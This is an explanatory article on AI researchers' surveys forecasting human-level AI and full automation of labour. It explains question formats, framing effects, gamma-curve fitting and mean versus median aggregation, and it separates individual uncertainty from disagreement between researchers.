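# How wide AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI are, and how much they depend on the question

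## What the surveys ask and how the answers are recorded

Surveys of experts are a main source of the dates people quote for when artificial intelligence (AI) will match humans at all work. The organisers ask AI researchers when machines will reach a stated level of ability, then combine the replies into a single forecast. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 forecast put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047 at 50%. That date combines 1,714 answers that lie decades apart, and it shifts by decades when the organisers ask the question differently.

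### Forecasts as curves

The surveys collect probabilities paired with dates, because a single year would not show how sure a respondent is.

A researcher surveyed in 2023 might give a 10% chance that machines reach the milestone within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 60. On a graph of probability against year, those answers are points at 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2083. A line through them is the researcher's *cumulative curve*, which shows the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by each year. The curve can flatten but never fall, because the chance that something has happened by 2050 cannot be smaller than the chance that it has happened by 2040.

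The same three answers also describe a probability distribution over dates, which is how the researcher divides 100% of belief among the years. Here 10% goes to the years up to 2028, 40% to the years from 2028 to 2043, another 40% to the four decades after that, and the last 10% to everything later, including never. The *median* is the year by which the total reaches 50%, here 2043. The *individual range* runs from the 10% year to the 90% year and is 55 years wide here. A wide range means that this one researcher is unsure. *Disagreement* is the spread of answers between researchers. Ten researchers could each give a range of five years and still differ from one another by half a century.

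One can read a cumulative curve in two directions, from a probability to a year or from a year to a probability. If a researcher has one curve in mind, the direction should not affect the answers, but AI Impacts asks in both directions and the answers differ.

### The two milestones, and how they relate to "AGI"

ESPAI has two milestones for human-level performance across the board: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, says HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

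Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A hospital that keeps its surgeons for legal reasons, or because patients prefer them, does not delay either milestone as long as a machine could do the surgery better and for less money.

For the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, respondents are also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 date is therefore a forecast for a world without, say, a war that stops research. Someone who thought such a war likely would have to give a later date if the assumption were dropped.

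In 2023 the date by which respondents gave FAOL an even chance was 2116, about seventy years later than for HLMI, even though the two milestones are nearly the same in theory, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. The FAOL group had first given dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

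Neither question uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which the press and company announcements usually use for AI with something like the full breadth of human ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reasonably groups the surveys' milestones under "AGI-related", but "AGI by 2047" rewords what the researchers answered. People use AGI in several senses, and HLMI is stricter than many of them. Many people would call a system AGI if it did all office work as well as a good employee, but it would fall short of HLMI if no robot could wire a house, or if the robot cost more than an electrician. HLMI is looser in another respect, because its definition uses the plural "machines", and a large collection of specialised ones would satisfy it. FAOL is looser still on one point, because its definition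 requires only that machines "could be built" for any given occupation.

Grace and colleagues are careful to distinguish what is being forecast when they compare their results with other forecasts. Some are about AGI and others are about "transformative AI", meaning AI with a very large effect on the economy. A system could have that effect without being general.

### Two formats for the same question

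For each milestone a respondent supplies three pairs, each made of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fixes one half of every pair and leaves the other half blank. In the *fixed-probabilities format* the respondent sees three probabilities and fills in the years. In the *fixed-years format* the respondent sees three time spans and fills in probabilities. For HLMI the two versions come to this:

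| Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|
| How many years until there is a … chance of HLMI? | How likely is it that HLMI exists within … years? |
| Small chance (10%): … years | 10 years: … % |
| Even chance (50%): … years | 20 years: … % |
| High chance (90%): … years | 40 years: … % |

The imaginary researcher above would write 5, 20 and 60 in the left-hand version and, with the same beliefs, roughly 25%, 50% and 75% in the right-hand version.

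The fixed-years version of the HLMI question uses 10, 20 and 40 years, but the survey's other fixed-years questions use 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. AI Impacts' summary page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), also gives the HLMI spans as 10, 20 and 40 years.

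The formats differ in how much of a person's curve they reveal. Someone who fills in years gives a median and a 10–90% range directly. Answers of 20%, 35% and 60% in the fixed-years format show only that the median is between 20 and 40 years away. The 90% year is beyond the last date offered, so analysts have to estimate it from a fitted curve.

AI Impacts randomly assigns equal shares of respondents to each format and keeps each person in the same format for the whole survey to avoid confusion. The 2023 survey had 875 usable HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. The even-chance date was 17 years away in one group and 34 in the other. Because respondents were assigned at random, a difference this large must come from the format and not from the people. A shift in answers caused by a feature of the question that should not matter is called a *framing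 effect*.

### From the answer box to the data file

Some answers make no sense as forecasts. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found that 206 respondents, about one in thirteen of those who answered any timing question, had at least once given probabilities that fell for later years. They excluded the 555 answers with falling probabilities, and another 117 in which the probabilities added up to 100 and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents presumably treated the three probabilities as shares of a whole, when they were meant to be cumulative. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, the exclusions came to just under 8% of the 17,793 answers to all the timing questions.

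Other answers only needed correcting. When the survey asked for a number of years and someone typed "2033", the team changed it to 10. The team kept "never" and "infinity" in the data as 100,000,000 years, and reports that the results did not depend on how large a number they chose.

The recorded data are three year–probability pairs per person per milestone. To turn these into a published forecast, an analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each response and then combine the distributions (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts averages the individual curves from both question formats into one *aggregate curve*. The 2047 date is the year in which that curve passes 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

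### The surveys and their samples

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013, before ESPAI, in which the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The poll's milestone has the same name as ESPAI's but is less demanding, requiring a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, using a milestone that required a machine to do all or almost all human tasks.

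| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012/13 | Four groups of AI specialists | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
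| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at leading venues | over 1,000 | — | — |

Only the ESPAI rows share a definition, so only they can be compared over time. The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not explain the jump. Grace and colleagues compared authors at the two original conferences with authors who had published only at the four new venues, and found that the two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months.

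The 2024 round went out around December. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they used very similar methods and almost identical questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate in the 2024 round was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The 2023 round is still the usual reference for human-level AI, and the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes its date of 2047.

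### Who answers

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong views on AI risk would have little effect on who took part. In a pilot, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so the organisers offered that sum to everyone.

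Only 15% of those invited responded. To compare respondents with non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. People in Asia were also somewhat under-represented. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Most of the other traits, including citation counts, showed no significant link with the HLMI forecast.

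This kind of check covers only what a stranger can find out about a person online. It cannot show whether people who ignored the email hold different views from otherwise similar people who answered it. Some indirect evidence suggests that few people quit the survey because of its subject. AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Non-response may have moved the 2047 date by a few years, but it can hardly explain the gap between the two formats, because the organisers assigned the formats at random among people who had already opened the survey.

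Grace and colleagues say that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly. Most respondents had not studied the question closely either. When the survey asked how much thought they had previously given to the timing of HLMI, 7.6% chose "a great deal". This is reassuring about bias, because it means that enthusiasts and campaigners cannot make up much of the sample. It also means that many of the dates may be estimates that people formed on the spot, while filling in a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes.

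## How wide the individual ranges are and how far researchers disagree

In Adamczewski's tabulation, the 2023 aggregate curve for HLMI passes 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. This 79-year gap could mean that most researchers are very unsure when HLMI will arrive, or that most are fairly sure but have different decades in mind. There is little to gain from comparing their views if they are all equally unsure. But if they are confident and disagree, many of them must be wrong, and looking at their reasons may reveal which.

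### Two ways to get a wide forecast

Suppose only two people, Ana and Ben, answer the survey, and the organisers average their curves. In one case, they are both unsure and agree completely, each giving a 10% chance of the milestone within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. In the other case, Ana is confident that the milestone will come in about 5 years, give or take one, and Ben is confident that it will come in about 60, give or take five.

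| | Ana's 10–90% range | Ben's 10–90% range | 10–90% range of the averaged curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and in agreement | 5–60 years | 5–60 years | 5–60 years |
| Confident and in disagreement | 4–6 years | 55–65 years | about 4–63 years |

The averaged ranges are almost equally wide. With only two people in each average, the shape of the curve still distinguishes the two pairs, because the confident pair's curve jumps to 50% around year 5 and then stays flat for nearly half a century. With 1,714 people whose dates are scattered, the flat stretches fill in, and the curve is smooth whether or not each person is confident.

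Statisticians separate the two components with a standard identity. Treat each person's forecast as a distribution with its own mean and its own variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and pool the distributions with equal weight. Then:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The average of the individual variances measures how unsure people are, and the variance of the individual means measures how far they disagree. Disagreement contributes nothing to the total variance for the unsure pair, but about 99% of it for the confident pair if both distributions are bell-shaped.

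Economists apply this identity to surveys in which each forecaster gives a probability distribution for future inflation. In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the total when inflation is at its target. When inflation is below target, forecasters disagree more, but each is as confident as before.

### Why means fail for these data

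The identity requires a mean and a variance for every respondent, which the ESPAI answers do not provide. Each person gives only three points, so the variance would depend heavily on the curve an analyst drew beyond the last point. A respondent who thinks HLMI may never happen has no finite mean date.

Because "never" was coded as 100,000,000 years, a few such answers can make the mean useless as a summary. Among people who gave years for HLMI, the mean time until a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Four "never" answers among the 875 usable ones are enough to produce a mean that large. The mean time until a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is still useless as a summary. It does show that nobody in this group answered "never" for the 50% chance, since one such answer would have raised the mean above 114,000 years.

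Quantiles avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the answers, and "never" comes last whether an analyst records it as a thousand years or a billion. The aggregate curve averages probabilities, which cannot go above 100%, so the size of the number used for "never" doesn't affect it either.

### What respondents wrote for HLMI

Adamczewski gives the following figures for the fixed-probabilities format, in years from 2023. The 15th and 85th percentiles enclose the middle 70% of answers.

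| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |

The median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years. This format's aggregate curve reaches 50% slightly sooner, at 17 years, because it averages whole curves instead of taking the middle answer.

Respondents disagree widely in every row. Even without the most extreme 30% of answers, the even-chance dates run from 2030 to 2073. These respondents all answered the same question in the same format, so differences in milestone or format can't explain the spread.

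Some respondents' forecasts contradict one another, so they cannot all reflect the same uncertainty. At least 15% of respondents, or about 130 people, gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. At least another 15% gave it a 90% chance or higher of arriving within 15 years, by 2038.

It is tempting to read down the middle column and conclude that a typical researcher has a range of 5 to 50 years. That would be a mistake, because the person with the median 10% year need not be the person with the median 90% year. Suppose five people give these ranges:

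| Respondent | 10% year | 90% year | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| E | 45 | 60 | 15 |

The median year for a 10% chance of HLMI is year 5 and the median for a 90% chance is year 50, as in the survey. Those medians are 45 years apart, but the median width of an individual's range is only 15 years. Much of the 45-year gap therefore reflects disagreement between people who expect HLMI soon and people who expect it late, rather than a typical respondent's own uncertainty.

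### How wide one person's range is

Subtracting each person's 10% year from their 90% year gives the actual width of that person's range. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can calculate these widths, but neither their article nor Adamczewski's reanalysis reports them.

The published percentiles set some limits on how many respondents have wide or narrow ranges. About 85% of respondents put the 10% year no more than 20 years away, and at least half put the 90% year 50 or more years away. At least about 35% of the sample must therefore be in both groups (85 + 50 − 100), and each of these people has a range of at least 30 years. At least 15% of the sample put the 90% year within 15 years, so their ranges are 15 years or less.

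So at least a third of the respondents in this format expressed uncertainty covering three decades or more, and at least one in seven gave a much narrower range. The true shares could be much larger. Even these minimum shares rule out two explanations for the wide aggregate: that every respondent is confident but they have different dates in mind, and that all respondents hold roughly the same wide curve.

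Individual ranges can be wider still among people who forecast AI for a living. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 10–90% ranges for the arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo's range spanned 168 years, from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's spanned 137, from 2028 to 2165. Those ranges are now out of date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The January ranges of two specialists don't show how wide a conference author's range would be, but they do show that a person can expect something soon and still leave a 10% chance that it is more than a century away.

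### The range of opinion

Researchers also disagree about how likely full automation is by a given date. Adamczewski estimates these probabilities by fitting a curve to each answer and combining the HLMI and FAOL questions with equal weight. The median probability that full automation will be feasible by 2048 is 20%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or below and another quarter at 60% or above. For 2103, the median is 80%, and the middle half of respondents still range from 25% to 100%.

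This band overstates how much researchers disagree because it pools answers about tasks with answers about occupations, and it combines both question formats. Two researchers with identical beliefs could land far apart in it because they saw different questions. Adamczewski acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. The HLMI table above is cleaner evidence because it avoids this pooling, though it covers only one format.

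Researchers also disagree about smaller milestones, such as automating the job of retail salesperson, one of the occupations in the survey. Adamczewski breaks down the answers of respondents who were all asked, in the same words, for the probability that machines could do the whole job by 2043. The middle half gave between 30% and 90%, and the middle 70% gave between 10% and 98%.

How researchers' forecasts are spread depends on the milestone. Their probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, with fewer in between, and Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised". For HLMI, he finds lopsided distributions but no strong division into two camps. An average HLMI forecast is therefore close to the views of a fair number of researchers, whereas an average FAOL forecast for late in the century can describe a position that few hold.

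Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% chose "a lot", while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". The options had no numbers, so someone might call a twenty-year difference moderate. Still, people who give HLMI a 1% chance by a certain date and people who give it 60% by the same date can hardly all be close to the typical view.

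### The narrow band on the published charts

The main ESPAI chart shows the aggregate curve with a thin shaded band around it. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average curve, so it shows how much the average might have moved if the survey had reached a different set of similar researchers. A casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which is wider.

The interval comes from a method called the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, and recalculates the average curve. After many repetitions, the analyst shades the region containing the middle 95% of the recalculated curves.

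A band of this kind gets narrower as the sample grows, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the probabilities that people give for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in both surveys, which is a lot of disagreement. The average would be accurate to within about 3 points with the 461 HLMI answers from 2022, and to within about 1.7 points with the 1,714 answers from 2023. In the caption to their chart, Grace and colleagues attribute the thinner band in 2023 to the larger sample and not to "respondents' predictions converging".

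They also plot a random selection of individual curves behind the average, which gives some idea of the real spread. Adamczewski replaces the confidence band with one showing the middle half of individual curves. He chose the middle half because wider bands were uninformative. A band containing 95% of the curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

Another chart in the article marks each milestone with a horizontal bar, from the year when the aggregate curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. Like the averaged ranges of Ana and Ben, each bar combines individual uncertainty with disagreement between researchers, and its length doesn't show how much comes from each. The bars do not measure sampling error.

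### How much background explains

If differences between places or career stages explained much of the disagreement, researchers within each group would disagree much less. The clearest such difference is an 11-year gap between the forecasts of respondents who studied in Asia as undergraduates and those of the rest. Grace and colleagues found in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys that people who had studied in Asia gave significantly earlier dates than people who had studied in North America. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, since it recurred in all three surveys, but none of them shows what causes it.

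The 11-year difference between averages is large, but researchers who studied on the same continent still disagree almost as much as the sample as a whole. The article does not report how much of the variance region explains, but a rough estimate is possible. About 39% of the respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. Two groups of those sizes, 11 years apart, would give a variance of about 29 (0.39 × 0.61 × 11²). The middle 70% of even-chance answers span 43 years, which for a bell-shaped distribution would imply a variance of about 430, so region would explain around 7% of it. The true share is probably smaller, because the real distribution has a long tail of very late dates.

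The tests that found no significant effect of citation counts or time in the field divided respondents into four groups of 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years. But they would probably have detected an effect large enough to explain most of a 43-year spread.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys the same people. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from a round in April and May 2026, which included a question about AGI.

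For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a lower bar than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

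Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then say when they expect this, assuming it happens. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive this century can therefore say so in the first answer, without entering a very large number in the second.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of recognition before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

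The Forecasting Research Institute words 2039 and 2065 as probabilities, so they are points on a forecast. They do not mean that a quarter of the experts named a year before 2039, and they do not show how far panelists disagree. The institute does not explain how it combined the individual answers. If it took the median of each answer separately, the 26-year gap is open to the same objection as the ESPAI medians, and need not match the width of any one expert's range.

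All three dates also assume that the panel will recognise AGI this century. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall even-chance date in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly, but it is a better figure to compare with ESPAI's 2047 than the headline year of 2050. LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's even though its milestone is easier and its experts answered more than two years after ESPAI's. This may be because the panel draws on different professions, and because it was forecasting when a majority of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a qualifying system appears.

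In an earlier analysis of the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation across all questions. By comparison, disagreement makes up only one-tenth of the total among inflation forecasters when inflation is at its target. The panel's split is an average over many questions and predates the AGI question, so the proportions for AGI could be different.

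LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also test whether their differences last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated questioning may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. After about nine months, 74% of participants were within one level of their first rating, while 15% had moved up and 11% had moved down by more than one level. This is only mild evidence that opinions are stable, because the average rating was close to 8 both times. If most people's ratings lie near 8, most would stay within a level of their first answer even if they had forgotten it and guessed again.

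## How three answers per person become one aggregate curve

AI Impacts calculates the 2047 date by cleaning the answers, fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaging the curves year by year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) introduced this procedure for the 2016 survey, and the later rounds kept it. Fitting and averaging both involve choices that can't be settled from the answers alone. Some of these choices barely change the date, while others move it by decades.

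### Cleaning

Besides the answers with falling probabilities, Grace and colleagues dropped three groups of answers from the 2023 data: 568 that were incomplete, 95 with no usable year, and 21 with no usable probability. When the meaning of an answer was clear, they corrected it instead, changing "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20. In 2023 they counted "never" as 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave.

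These rules remove impossible or unreadable answers, but not answers that are merely extreme. People who give a 0% chance for every date, or a 100% chance for every date, stay in the data, and their answers cause problems later.

### Fitting a curve to three points

The survey team fits each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. After t years, its cumulative curve stands at:

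F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The analyst can adjust two numbers, the shape k and the scale θ. Doubling θ doubles the number of years the curve takes to reach any given probability. The shape controls how the curve starts. If k is 1, the curve is exponential, so the chance that the milestone arrives in the coming year, if it hasn't already, stays the same. If k is above 1, that chance starts at zero and rises.

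To choose k and θ, the team minimises the squared-error loss. For a person who gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, this is:

squared-error loss = Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Using the method of least squares, a computer tries different values of k and θ until it has made the sum as small as it can.

### A worked example

Carla and David are invented respondents, and each gives the median answers from the half of the 2023 survey that got their question format. Carla, who gets the fixed-probabilities format, answers 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. David, who gets the fixed-years format, answers 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

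The best fit for Carla has k ≈ 1.59 and θ ≈ 15.6 years. It gives 9.5%, 50.4% and 89.5% at her three dates, so it misses each answer by about half a percentage point. David's best fit, with k ≈ 1.29 and θ ≈ 40 years, is less close. It gives 12.6%, 27.0% and 51.1% where he answered 10%, 30% and 50%.

The analyst then averages the two curves at every year. At 20 years, for instance, Carla's curve stands at 50.4% and David's at 27.0%, so the average is 38.7%. Reading dates off the three curves gives:

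| Years until the curve reaches | Carla | David | Average of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 19.8 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| 90% | 50.8 | 111 | 84 |

The combined forecast has a median of about 27 years and a 10–90% range of 6 to 84 years. Combining the real survey's 1,714 curves in the same way gives a median of 24 years.

David never gave a probability above 50%, so the 111 years in his column come from the gamma curve. An exponential curve through his last answer, 50% at 40 years, also passes close to his 30% answer, but it reaches 90% only after 133 years. Nothing David wrote favours one date over the other. The 84 years in the last column also depend on how his curve is extended past 50%, because Carla's curve is already above 98% by then and the average reaches 90% only when David's reaches about 81%.

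### How badly a gamma curve can fit

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ, so it can pass through two of a person's points but generally not all three. Matching David's first and last answers exactly fixes both numbers, and the curve then gives 24% at 20 years, where David said 30%. Least squares instead spreads the error over all three answers.

Adamczewski examined how large these errors are in the 2023 data. The typical fit is acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% of cases the curve matches two answers almost perfectly and misses the third altogether. The missed answer is always the one for 10% or 90%. In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives more than 99.9%.

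He blames the squared-error loss, which counts a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve. A fit of 60% for someone who answered 50% is a mild distortion. The respondent who answered 90% was offering odds of 9 to 1, and the fitted curve turned them into odds of about 7,000 to 1. The squared error is about 0.01 in both cases. Adamczewski recommends the log loss:

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]

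Log loss rises steeply when a curve approaches 0% or 100% at a date about which the respondent was not certain, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is very large and negative. Compared with a perfect fit, the miss at 90% adds over 25 times as much log loss as the miss at 50%. When Adamczewski refitted the curves using log loss, the extreme misses disappeared.

He also replaced the gamma family with what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass through all three points. The exact method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. He tried other standard families too, such as the Weibull.

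None of this made much difference to the aggregate. Adamczewski describes the effect of the curve family as minimal. He says he does not fully understand why, but suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones. Some arithmetic supports this explanation. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in some year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and in practice the bad fits err in different years and sometimes in opposite directions. The poor fits therefore have very little effect on the 2047 date, though they matter a good deal when estimating what a particular respondent believed, such as how wide that person's range is.

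### Mean or median

The averaging rule matters more. An analyst could replace the mean of everyone's probabilities for a year with the median, which is the probability given by the middle person's curve.

Suppose a third person, Mia, joins the confident Ana (about 5 years) and Ben (about 60) from the earlier example. Mia is sure the milestone will come in 20 years, give or take two. The mean of their three curves has a 10–90% range of roughly 5 to 62 years. The median curve is Mia's, with a range of 18 to 22 years. In year 20, for example, Ana's curve is at 100% and Ben's is at 0%, so Mia's is in the middle.

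Disagreement among the researchers widens the mean curve, but the median leaves most of it out. A narrower median curve therefore doesn't show that the researchers are more certain than the mean curve suggests.

With real answers, the median curve also starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher, so it climbs more steeply. In early years most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull the mean above the median. In the 2023 fixed-years data, the mean probability of HLMI within 10 years is 18% and the median is 10%. Within 40 years the figures are 55% and 50%. In late years most people are close to 100% and a minority of doubters pull the mean down. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey.

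A survey on a different question has the same pattern. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports forecasts by AI researchers and members of the public of when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. For the researchers, the fitted curves give:

| By the end of the forecast year | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 23% | 10% |
| 2040 | 41% | 33% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
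| 2060 | 57% | 59% |

The two rules agree almost exactly in the year when the probability is about 50%, and differ most in the early years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in its 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. It used a third rule, drawing one gamma curve from the median k and the median θ across respondents. This curve was steeper than the mean curve but reached 50% in nearly the same year. When applied to the 2016 ESPAI data, the third rule gave a 50% year of 2058, compared with 2061 under the original method.

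They chose the rule partly because earlier research suggested that it gives more accurate forecasts and because outliers affect it less. Adamczewski prefers an ordinary median but rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". He chose it for the practical reason that it gives the same curve whether one combines the curves vertically, taking everyone's probability for a given year, or horizontally, taking everyone's year for a given probability.

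Averaging years horizontally would give Ana and Ben a joint 10–90% range of about 30 to 36 years, a period in which neither expects human-level AI to arrive. The method would also fail on the survey data, because "never" answers can't be averaged with years.

### Why not average the odds?

Some forecasting researchers recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all n people's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

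The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether people who say 0.1% have good reasons for such confidence.

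This calculation doesn't work for ESPAI, so the question doesn't arise. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the aggregate 0%, whatever the other 1,713 people answered. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the aggregate 100%. If the data contain both, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. At least 15% of the people in the fixed-years format gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving within 10 years, and more than a quarter gave a 100% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2073. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% in a given year that a computer rounds them to exactly those values.

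An analyst can avoid this by replacing extreme values with milder ones, such as by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the choice of cut-off largely determines the answer. Adamczewski tried several cut-offs and found that the geometric mean of odds gives roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean if every probability below about 10% is raised to 10% and every probability above about 90% is lowered to 90%. He considers that extreme, and it is an odd way to treat a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

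### Adamczewski's estimate

Adamczewski's preferred summary uses flexible curves and the median. It also combines the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, a step whose merits depend on whether the two questions describe the same event. Fewer people answered the FAOL question, so he resamples their answers until both questions have equal weight. His figures for the published method and for his own are:

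| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Published method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% year is 2047 in the first row and 2073 in the last, but this 26-year difference doesn't isolate the effect of the median on the HLMI forecast, because the last row also includes the FAOL answers, which are much later. Most of the difference probably comes from pooling the two sets of answers, since the 50% year moved little in the other surveys when only the averaging rule changed.

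Adamczewski's 80% year comes before both published ones, and using the median instead of the mean must be the reason. Pooling adds later answers, which cannot make a date earlier, and the curve family has little effect. The median follows the majority, who are nearly certain late in the century, while the doubters hold the mean curve down for decades with HLMI and centuries with FAOL. At 20%, pooling and the median both make the date later, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

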